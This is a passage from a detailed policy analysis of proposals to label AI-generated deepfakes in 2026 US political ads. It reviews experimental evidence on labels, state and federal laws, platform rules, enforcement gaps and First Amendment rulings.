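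Etzioni's rule would make this a permanent risk, because some deceptive ads could legally run without a label. A viewer who had learned to look for labels might trust Jasmine Crockett's synthetic crowd more. The risk would be greater if many sponsors ignored the rule.

**Viewers may distrust true content.** In the AAPC experiment, the notice reduced trust even in the version of the ad that used no AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* suggests a reason: people confuse the authenticity of an image with the truth of the claim beside it. A label on the Schumer ad could therefore lead some viewers to doubt that he made the remark, which would help him avoid responsibility for it.

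The effect does not always go in that direction. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. The result may not apply to attack ads, because some readers may regard AI as a knowledgeable source on science.

General warnings have worked less well than labels on particular videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after learning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent correctly selected the single fake, and nearly half selected more than one video. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but it lowered their guilt ratings, even for the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings at all. Etzioni's rule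 has an advantage here because it labels particular ads.

**Viewers may stop paying attention.** Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels had less effect the more often people saw them. Their participants saw one label once, at a time when many Americans knew little about generative AI, so the results may overstate the effect on a voter who sees dozens of labels before an election. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves it's real. A rule that required labels on every use of AI would produce the most fatigue. A consent rule would produce less, though it would still require labels on obvious jokes.

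**Politicians may dismiss genuine footage as fake.** Such denials become more believable as people become more aware of deepfakes, an effect known as the liar's dividend, and labels may increase that awareness. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Walker that such denials are a greater danger than people being fooled by fakes.

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment shows how the liar's dividend could work. When they falsely described the real confession as a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29, so the false warning helped a guilty man. In the third experiment, the same false warning had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance (the rating fell from 2.00 to 1.56). In both experiments, the warning seemed to come from a neutral source. A politician who calls an embarrassing video fake has an obvious motive to lie, so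 viewers may be less willing to believe him.

Clark and Lewandowsky also cite a 2025 study by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno that tested such denials in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. Such denials may start to work against video too as more people learn how easy it is to fake.

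The dispute over Peggy Flanagan's image comes closest among the well-known 2026 cases, but it is not a true example because nobody claimed that she had really posed with the money.

If sponsors reliably obeyed a labelling rule, it could make it harder for politicians to dismiss genuine footage as synthetic, because they would have to explain why it had no label. But nearly three-quarters of known AI-generated ads were unlabelled in October 2026, so the lack of a label was no evidence that footage was real.

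### Reasons for a label that changes few minds

A label can also work by discouraging sponsors from making deepfakes. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, people rated candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads had a disclaimer, and the drop was larger for attack ads. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," Scott Brennen, who led the research, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

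The labels had small effects, but under a consent rule the harm to sponsors' reputations would fall mostly on those running attack ads, since candidates can consent to synthetic versions of themselves. Sponsors would suffer this harm even if viewers also thought worse of the target. However, the experiment tested ads from candidates, while many real ads come from outside groups, which aren't on the ballot. Sponsors can also avoid most of the harm by making the label too small to notice, so a minimum size matters as much for deterrence as for informing viewers.

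Evidence from actual campaigns is weaker. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found no overall link between state laws on AI in elections and how much AI content candidates produced. Federal candidates used slightly less AI content when a state law applied, but the researchers caution that this does not show the laws caused the difference.

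This is not a good test of whether labels deter deepfakes. Most of the laws cover only deceptive content, often only in the last months before an election, while the researchers measured AI content whether or not it was deceptive and did not examine video. A law could stop a campaign from faking its opponent's voice without affecting its use of a chatbot to write emails.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also checked 505 posts with images that their detector had flagged as AI-generated, and none carried a disclosure. But many of those images could be ordinary photographs that needed no disclosure. When tested on images that earlier researchers had classified, the detector wrongly flagged about one in ten of those made without AI, which is more than the 6.1 per cent of images it flagged in the campaign data.

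Labels might even encourage the use of AI by making it seem more acceptable. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20 per cent of Republican consultants and 11 per cent of Democratic consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not disclose it. With disclosure, the figures were 68 and 56 per cent. Consultants who consider labelled deepfakes ethical may make more of them, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee was willing to run its Talarico ad with a label.

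Labels are more clearly useful to journalists. A reporter who sees one doesn't have to prove that a video is synthetic and can go straight to checking its claims. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project also find some AI-generated ads by searching for their labels. Even a label that most viewers miss can be useful, because a single reporter who notices it can tell the public.

Labels can also be defended out of respect for the person depicted. Putting words in someone's mouth without permission arguably wrongs that person even if nobody is fooled, and by labeling the ad, the advertiser at least admits publicly that the person took no part. This argument fits especially well with a rule that requires labels when the person hasn't consented. But the admission is a limited remedy if viewers still think worse of the person, and Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should also consider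 removing or prohibiting deepfakes.

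## What do laws and platforms already require?

No federal law requires a label on AI-generated election messages, but most states require one on some of them, and the largest platforms have similar rules for political ads. Few of these rules depend on consent the way Etzioni's does. State enforcement has been slow and has reached few ads.

### The state laws

In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. According to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 28 of those states required disclosure. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned some deepfakes even if they were labeled. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), which also used NCSL data, reported in August that courts had permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii.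 That left 26 states with a disclosure law in effect and three with a ban.

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 states but lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban. NCSL is probably right about Oregon, since OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) describes a complaint there under a disclosure law. California is harder to classify because MultiState does not name AB 2355, another 2024 law, among the blocked laws. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, AB 2355 requires political committees to state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence".

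States have moved faster on sexual deepfakes. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on deepfakes showing explicit sexual acts or other sensitive content, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*.

Most of the election laws apply only if a reasonable person would think the depicted events really happened. Some also require intent. Carlton Fields' *Is AI Asking for Your Vote?* described Florida's law in 2024 as requiring a label when an ad shows a person doing something that never happened and the sponsor meant to injure someone.

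Laws that depend on consent are less common, and they usually do more than require a label. In July 2026 Hawaii prohibited deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. Etzioni's rule has a similar trigger, but Axios describes Hawaii's law as a prohibition and doesn't mention a label as an alternative. The law isn't specific to elections. Montana and Virginia treat a person's likeness somewhat like property, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein. A candidate there could sue over an unauthorised AI imitation much as a company sues over a trademark. Some states with such laws exempt political campaigns.

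### New York's disclosure law

New York's legislature added AI to its election law in 2024. The official text, New York State Senate's *Political communication*, requires a label when all of these conditions hold:

1. A person or organisation distributes or publishes a political communication.
2. The communication contains an image, video, audio or text that a reasonable person could not distinguish from reality, by sight or by sound.
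3. It depicts something that did not happen, or significantly alters something that did.
4. Someone made or changed it with AI or any other software or technological means.
5. The distributor actually knows that it is materially deceptive.

The label must read "This video has been manipulated", or the same sentence with "image" or "audio". It must be easy to read and no smaller than other text in the ad. A radio ad or automated call must include a spoken notice at the beginning and end and, if it is longer than two minutes, at least every two minutes in between. For video, the law does not specify when the label must appear or for how long, so a sponsor could argue that showing it in the last second is enough.

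Satire and parody are exempt, as are news reports that acknowledge doubts about the material. A broadcaster or streaming service is exempt if it has its own consistent labelling requirements and has told the buyer about them. Platforms are exempt for content that others provide.

The duty to label applies whether or not the depicted person consented. A candidate whose face or voice appears in an unlabelled deepfake can ask a court to stop its distribution and award legal costs, but only if the defendant distributed it without the depicted person's consent and knew or had reason to know that it was deceptive. The candidate must prove the use of deceptive media by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The court must give the case priority.

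These conditions give different results from Etzioni's rule for several of the 2026 ads. Bruce Blakeman's basketball dunk would need no label in New York, because nobody would mistake it for reality. It is less clear whether his *South Park* imitation would need one, because it uses cloned voices. A realistic synthetic crowd at a candidate's own rally would need a label in New York but not under Etzioni's rule. However, an opponent who did not appear in that ad could not use the right to sue that New York gives candidates.

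On 10 August 2026 Jay Jacobs, chair of the state Democratic Party, complained to the Board of Elections that Blakeman's ads broke this law. *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Jacobs also objected to Blakeman paying for them with public matching funds, which the state gives to candidates who raise small donations. Newsday had found at least 17 videos, posted between 1 January and 17 July, that seemed to contain AI-generated content. Many ended with a notice, but some had none. The board declined to comment.

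The board does not appear to have announced a decision before the election. The outcome would have depended largely on the satire exemption that Blakeman's campaign claimed. City & State wrote in May that no court had yet tested the law containing that exemption. The complaint was also slower than the remedy the law offers candidates, who can ask a court for an order with expedited hearings. Kathy Hochul could have done so, but Zohran Mamdani, who was not a candidate in the race, would have had a much weaker claim to that remedy.

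### Minnesota's criminal law

Minnesota made some election deepfakes a crime in 2023, as MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws (Manipulated Media)* reported. A label is no defence. Under section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes, as amended in 2024, a person commits the crime by distributing a deepfake, or agreeing to distribute one, if all of these conditions hold:

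1. The deepfake is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it shows a real person's speech or conduct.
2. The person who distributes it knows it is a deepfake or recklessly disregards the possibility.
3. The depicted person did not consent.
4. The distributor intends to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.
5. Distribution takes place within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting has begun for a primary or general election.

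A first offence can bring up to 90 days in jail and a fine of up to $1,000, and a convicted candidate can lose the nomination or the office. Prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate the deepfake is likely to injure can also ask a court to stop it.

Minnesota's law has the same consent condition as Etzioni's proposed rule, but a prosecutor there must also prove four other conditions. Intent is rarely the hardest of the four to prove.

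The ad that showed Peggy Flanagan with a pile of cash began airing in late May, around the time of the party convention, so its earliest airings may have fallen within the first period. Absentee voting in Minnesota starts 46 days before an election, so the second period began on 26 June for the 11 August primary. Any airings between the convention and 26 June would have fallen outside both periods, even though voters were choosing between Flanagan and Angie Craig. The law would have covered any airings from 26 June on, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that a reasonable person would believe the scene was real.

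The table compares the two statutes with Etzioni's one-sentence rule.

| | New York | Minnesota | Etzioni's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the depiction look real? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does consent matter? | Only in a candidate's lawsuit | Yes | Yes |
| Must the sponsor intend to affect the election? | No | Yes, or to injure a candidate | No |
| Does it apply all year? | Yes | No | Not specified |
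| Does a label make the ad acceptable? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it cover fakes made without AI? | Yes | Yes | No |

Maryland's ban, which took effect on 1 June 2026, applies all year but has other limits. It covers only people who knowingly or recklessly make, use or spread a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a vote. According to the Kansas Press Association article, the law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition, but does not define that harm. Misleading voters about a candidate may therefore not be enough to violate it. By early November, officials had received five complaints and found one violation, an ad that misinformed voters, according to WCBM's *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits* (2026).

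In August, *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026) proposed a similar combination for Utah, which already requires disclosure. In the 45 days before an election or nominating convention, the state senator's draft would prohibit realistic AI-generated deepfakes made without consent and intended to injure a candidate or influence the result.

### Oklahoma and California

Oklahoma had no labelling law when the deepfakes of Mike Mazzei and Charles McCall appeared. The *Tracker* maintained by the advocacy group Public Citizen lists three Oklahoma bills that failed in May 2026, the month the Mazzei ad began running. Ramos (2026), in *Will Oklahoma join more than 30 other states regulating AI in elections?*, reported in August that the state's Ethics Commission, which regulates campaigns, was considering rules on the subject, while legislators had yet to act.

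The Oklahoma Ethics Commission met on 10 September to discuss how it would probably write disclosure rules, and its executive director, Lee Anne Bruce Boone, reviewed the constitutional questions. Ramos (2026), in *Oklahoma Ethics Commission inches toward disclosure rules around AI political messaging*, described the commission as getting closer to rules, but it had none in place for the November election. Under the state constitution, the commission's rules go to the legislature, which can reject them. Bills on the subject have failed there in two sessions, though Governor Kevin Stitt, a Republican, has publicly spoken of the need to regulate AI-generated election messages.

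After losing in court, California is trying again to regulate AI-generated political content. An ad in July showed Governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks the next governor. In August, legislators were working on new rules for such content, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). One earlier bill, AB 502, passed the lower house in April 2025 but stalled that September.

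Part of California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. Axios reports that it requires disclosure of AI-generated images without singling out elections. The act mainly regulates companies that make AI tools, not campaigns. Disclosure could help someone prove that an image is synthetic, but it would not establish whether the person shown had agreed to it.

### The federal position

In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, turned down Public Citizen's petition for a rule on AI-generated ads. It instead issued an interpretation that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

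That ban is narrow. It prohibits federal candidates and people working for them from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. It may not cover an ad that names its real sponsor but shows an opponent saying something foolish. The relevant part of the ban also does not cover independent super PACs, and outside groups paid for most of the advertising in the largest Senate races.

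As *Deepfake Crackdowns* explains, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on automated phone calls. That July, it proposed a rule that would have required broadcasters and cable and satellite operators to ask sponsors whether a political ad contained AI-generated content, tell the audience if it did, and record the answer in a public file. The proposal did not cover ads on social media or internet streaming services.

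Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner who had opposed the proposal, became the agency's chairman in January 2025. The proposal had still not become a rule by the midterms. Dale Leal (2026) reported on 24 October, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that the use of AI in politics was unregulated at the federal level.

Congress has considered both parts of Etzioni's rule but passed neither. In May 2024 a Senate committee approved one bill to require labels on AI-generated political ads and another to ban deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates. *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Merkley's office, describes a newer bill meant to stop AI from being used for mass voter suppression. It cites the New Hampshire calls and the fake images of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump.

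Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats told Axios before the election that they planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power. If it passed both chambers, that bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House released a framework for a federal standard that would override state AI rules (Hayden,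 *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026).

A federal statute that overrode state regulation of AI in general could include election deepfake laws unless Congress wrote an exception, though they are not the most obvious target. Hayden writes that the administration justifies the framework by citing broad laws such as Colorado's AI act, and the framework's test concerns burdens on AI companies. Most deepfake laws place their duties on campaigns and other sponsors. Public Citizen warned in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that the proposals would nullify state laws without replacing them with federal protections. An executive order cannot nullify state laws by itself, since the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

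### Platforms, stations and streaming services

Google introduced a labelling rule for election ads in November 2023, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in January 2024. Both companies rely on advertisers to declare synthetic content when they submit an ad. Google's rule covers realistic depictions of people saying or doing things they did not say or do, and of events that did not happen. Meta's also covers realistic people who do not exist, so it would apply to an ad with invented supporters or criminals, which Etzioni's rule would not cover. Both companies exempt minor edits such as cropping or colour correction.

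Neither rule depends on consent, so a candidate who approved a realistic synthetic version of himself would still have to declare it. According to the Wiley Rein overview, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube still had disclosure rules for political ads in June 2026.

X, which resumed selling political ads in the United States in 2023, has relied more on a general policy against misleading synthetic media. Users can label a post "Made with AI", as Blakeman's campaign did, but X depends on them to add the label.

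Television stations have less freedom than platforms to reject political ads. Under section 315 of the federal Communications Act, a broadcaster that runs a candidate's own ad may not censor it, even if the ad is false. Stations may refuse ads from super PACs and other outside groups. The "doesn't air" half of Etzioni's rule would therefore conflict with federal law for candidates' own ads, unless Congress changed that law. New York's statute avoids this conflict by not requiring anyone to cancel, edit or label an ad where federal law forbids it.

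The section does not apply to internet streaming services such as Hulu, Netflix and Amazon's Prime Video, so they can set their own terms for political ads or refuse them. In New York, a service that accepts them can protect itself from liability by adopting a labelling policy and telling each buyer about it. The service does not have to check whether the buyer told the truth to keep this protection.

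### Why disclosure is still rare

Nearly three-quarters of the AI-generated ads that researchers had found by October had no label. Many of the unlabelled ads were probably legal, because the count includes ads with synthetic scenery and ads in states with no labelling law.

**The states with the most expensive races had weak rules or none.** Public Citizen's tracker lists no enacted law in Ohio or Georgia, and a Georgia bill failed in January 2026 after passing both chambers in different forms the year before. Texas has a ban, but MultiState reports that it applies only in the 30 days before an election. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released its ad with a synthetic James Talarico in March, almost eight months before the general election. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that AI-generated ads ran in contests from the US Senate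 to the Missouri House, and that neither state required disclosure. Massachusetts's temporary law expired in February 2025, and *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reports that its replacement had stalled in the state Senate.

**Some laws leave out important elections or speakers.** Louisiana's June 2026 law requires warnings on certain ads that falsely depict candidates, but it excludes candidates for federal office, including Congress. Exemptions for satire matter everywhere because attack ads often contain jokes. In November a Colorado hearing officer dismissed state senator Cathy Kipp's complaint about an AI-generated video that showed her as a grocery cashier. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* reports that the officer considered the video protected parody and satire.

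**Fines are small next to the cost of advertising.** Louisiana's maximum fine of $2,000 is about 0.3 per cent of the $623,000 that sponsors spent on the average AI-generated ad in the October count. Maryland's maximum is $5,000. Both states also allow prison sentences, up to two years in Louisiana and five in Maryland, but a prosecutor has to choose to bring the case and then prove it. Campaign lawyers may take the risk of prison more seriously than a fine, though an aggressive sponsor could reasonably expect never to face trial.

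Decisions come late, and a correction after the vote cannot restore a candidate's chance of winning. The Colorado ruling was reported on 25 November, more than three weeks after the election, when two other deepfake complaints still awaited review. An Oregon complaint about an allegedly altered photograph was still a possible test case on 21 October. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a former legislator and a political committee.

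Late decisions might still deter sponsors in the next election if penalties were large and rulings predictable. In 2026 they were neither.

### Who would check consent and AI use?

Etzioni's one-sentence rule does not name an enforcer. In the simplest arrangement, the sponsor would sign a declaration before buying airtime, answering three questions:

- Did anyone use AI to make or alter a depiction of a real person?
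- Who is that person?
- Did that person agree in writing to this depiction?

A sponsor who answered yes to the last question would attach the release. If the sponsor answered no, the station or platform would check that the ad carried the label. A false declaration would be a separate offence, and the penalty could rise with the amount spent on the ad.

The person depicted in an ad is best placed to catch a sponsor that lies about consent. Talarico would know that he had not agreed to the Republican committee's video, and a public archive of declarations would let him see whether the committee claimed he had. Broadcasters already keep public records of political ad purchases. Relying on the depicted person works less well when that person is dead or is a private citizen who never sees the ad.

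Checking whether a sponsor used AI is harder. A station could run suspicious ads through detectors, but as the TrueMedia example showed, even a fairly accurate detector wrongly flags many ads when most are genuine. A regulator investigating a complaint could instead ask for the original footage and production files. Colorado's law gives investigators more evidence by requiring the ad's metadata (descriptive information stored in the file) to include the disclosure, the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time. A dishonest sponsor can delete metadata or leave it out, so its absence would have to count as a violation.

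Legislators could avoid most of this difficulty by dropping the AI requirement. New York's law covers a false and realistic depiction made with any software, so the dispute over how the Flanagan image was made would matter much less there. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) argues against defining such laws by technology, because a narrow definition lets a dishonest sponsor produce the same lie with another tool, and a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete. Ordinary editing would also be covered by a rule that applied to all software but kept Etzioni's consent trigger, since a cropped or brightened photograph of an opponent would then need a label. Such a rule would need to be limited to depictions of things the person did not say or do.

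Someone would also have to rule on disputes within days. A state election board could do this if it had staff on call and a deadline, and a court could do it under a procedure like New York's. For ads in federal races, the Federal Election Commission is the obvious national regulator, but its authority over campaign money does not cover every video a volunteer posts for free. The FCC could require stations, but not social media companies, to collect declarations. A national version of Etzioni's rule would therefore need Congress to give one agency authority over sponsors, wherever their ads appeared.

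## Would the rule survive in court?

A narrow law that only required a label would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a ban on airing deepfakes would probably fail, and part of it would conflict with federal broadcasting law. The Supreme Court has not ruled on election deepfakes. But between August 2025 and September 2026, federal judges ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana that let at least some speakers avoid penalties by adding a label.

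### The constitutional tests

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Streaming services and social media platforms could adopt Etzioni's rule as their own policy without raising a First Amendment question, unless officials pressured them into it. The constitutional tests matter if Congress or a state turns the rule into law.

A judge first decides whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Unlike a limit on loudspeaker volume, a labelling rule for political deepfakes almost certainly is content-based, because nobody can tell whether it applies without looking at what an ad shows. Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Most laws fail this test. A law that favours one side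 of a debate, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination, is even harder to defend.

Disclosure rules for campaign spending face a milder test called exacting scrutiny. The rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. Since 2021 it must also be narrowly tailored, but it need not be the least restrictive option. Much of the legal dispute over labels is about which of the two tests applies.

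### The label

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the decision best known for letting corporations spend freely on elections, eight of the nine justices also upheld a federal requirement for notices in political ads. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to advertise its film about Hillary Clinton without the notice. The law required a spoken statement of who was responsible for the ad, along with text on screen for at least four seconds. The Court upheld the requirement even though two of the ads were only ten seconds long. It reasoned that the notices stopped nobody from speaking and prevented confusion about whether a candidate or party had paid for the ad.

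A label such as "James Talarico did not record this video" serves a similar purpose because it corrects a mistake about whose message the viewer is watching. The label "AI generated" is further from the precedent because it describes how the sponsor made the ad. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also let San Francisco require political ads to name their main donors and the donors behind those donors.

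Other Supreme Court rulings favour opponents of labels. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. Although the statement was true and useful, the state was still dictating what the fundraisers said. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court rejected notices that California required from pregnancy centres. One objection was that a centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to surround those two words with a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

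A label on a political ad could therefore fail because it is too large, even if every word is true. But voters often miss small labels. Federal rules already require sponsors' names in televised political ads to fill at least 4 per cent of the picture's height for at least four seconds, and that standard may be the best compromise. A drafter could require the same size whenever the synthetic person is on screen. Such a label would be easier to see than the faint text in the Talarico ad and would leave most of the picture to the sponsor.

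### Keeping an ad off the air

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down that law by six votes to three. Four of the six applied strict scrutiny and rejected the idea that the First Amendment doesn't protect false speech in general. The other two applied a less strict test but agreed that the law went too far, and they warned that punishing lies would be especially risky in politics.

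The government can still punish some falsehoods, including defamation, fraud and perjury. These usually involve a specific harm, such as a damaged reputation or stolen money. Supporters of deepfake laws can argue that Alvarez lied only about himself, while a deepfake copies another person's face and voice and is closer to impersonation. The justices accepted laws against impersonating government officials, but they have never extended that reasoning to attack ads.

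Parody has even stronger protection. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the magazine had published a fake liquor advertisement, labeled as a parody in small print, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe drunken incest with his mother. Although Falwell had not consented, the Court unanimously denied him damages for emotional distress because no reader could reasonably have taken the story as fact. A ban on depicting people without their consent would have covered that advertisement, and it would cover Bruce Blakeman's basketball dunk.

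A ban also stops speech before a court has found it unlawful. Judges call this a prior restraint and rarely allow it, especially shortly before an election.

### What judges have decided about deepfake laws

The table gives the main decisions on state laws.

| Law | What it did | Decision | Whom the decision protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Banned deceptive election content likely to harm a candidate; satire needed a label | Judge struck it down, August 2025 | The plaintiffs |
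| California AB 2655 | Made large platforms block deceptive content about candidates | Judge struck it down, August 2025; state appealed | The plaintiffs |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Banned deceptive election ads unless they had a label | Judge permanently stopped officials from enforcing it, January 2026 | Everyone, against state enforcement |
| Montana SB 25 | Required a label on AI-generated ads meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters | Judge temporarily stopped enforcement, September 2026 | The plaintiffs |
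| Minnesota section 609.771 | Made some deepfakes a crime | Appeals court refused to stop enforcement, February 2026, without deciding whether the law is constitutional | Nobody |

The California case began with a video that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published in July 2024. The video used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris call herself "the ultimate diversity hire", and Governor Newsom denounced it. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the nonprofit law firm that represents Kohls, says in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that it sued minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. The satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

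In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the New Hampshire robocall as evidence of the danger. But he found viewpoint discrimination in AB 2839, because the law punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one. He also objected that any recipient of a fake could sue. His order protects only the named plaintiffs, and it did not concern AB 2355, California's separate labelling law for political committees.

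AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label, in type so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for satire "would kill the joke." California asked him to remove the size requirement and keep the rest. He refused, because the remaining rule would have singled out satire for labelling and left out more harmful fakes. His criticism may not rule out a law that requires labels on deceptive content in general. But he also held that strict scrutiny applies to compelled political labels, and he rejected the state's comparison with campaign finance notices.

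Hawaii's law was closer to Etzioni's rule because it barred people from distributing a fake without a label. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the label had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as the largest text. The maker of an edited video also had to cite the original footage. Judge Shanlyn Park treated the label as compelled speech and adopted Mendez's point that a label ruins the joke. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, had planned to post an AI-generated image of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels."

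**Vague standards.** Hawaii's law applied to anyone who recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. Park considered this too subjective, because a speaker would have to guess how voters might react. Mendez made a similar criticism of California's law, pointing out that a fake speech in favour of open borders might help a candidate with some voters and hurt her with others. Etzioni's rule avoids this subjectivity because it does not mention harm. Hawaii's law also covered private messages, as the state's lawyer conceded at the hearing. Etzioni's rule would avoid that problem too if it covered only paid ads.

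**Less restrictive alternatives.** Both judges thought states could rely more on fact-checking, public education and existing laws. Hawaii's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people identify deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban, which is a weak defence under strict scrutiny. Park also found no evidence in the legislative record that Hawaii had considered alternatives.

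The judges were too optimistic about some of these alternatives. In the experiments described earlier, fact-checks did not fully repair the damage from deepfakes, and a general warning made viewers doubt a real confession. But under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that the alternatives would fail, and neither state did. A legislature that wants its law to survive should collect that evidence before it votes.

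It should also check the evidence carefully. In Minnesota, a judge threw out an expert declaration about deepfakes because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

The Montana decision is the most direct warning for Etzioni's rule. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes a law that let campaigns run AI-generated attacks in the 60 days before an election only if they added a prescribed disclaimer. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, who said shortly before the court hearing that he would dismiss their complaints.

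AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that Judge Susan Watters found Montana's law to be based on both content and viewpoint, and not narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. The ruling is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. The law's reference to intent to injure a candidate probably contributed to the viewpoint problem, and a consent rule does not need that reference.

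California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit. In a 2024 case about social media companies, that court held that even a pure transparency requirement faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. Mendez and Park both relied on that decision. Judges in other circuits do not have to follow it, so the three defeats are weaker evidence about the rest of the country than they seem.

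A case in New Mexico, which is in a different circuit, could provide a test. In August 2026, The Babylon Bee asked a court there to block HB 182, another labelling law. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), the legal group behind the motion, objects to the law's "large, government-scripted disclaimer".

### The unresolved Minnesota cases

Minnesota's law is especially relevant because it depends partly on consent, but judges have so far decided only procedural questions about it. Colloton (2026) wrote the opinion in *Kohls v. Ellison* for the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota. He held that Kohls could not challenge the law because he had labelled his Harris video as parody, so a reasonable person would not take it as fact. The statute has no exception for labelled deepfakes, but under this reading a parody label has much the same effect as an exception would.

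In its petition for a rehearing, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video itself. A title may not stay with a video when people share it. Elon Musk reposted the video on X without saying that it was a parody, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, shared his post. The court agreed that Franson could sue, because viewers might have believed the version she shared. But it refused a preliminary injunction to Franson, who had voted for the law, because she had waited more than 16 months to ask for one.

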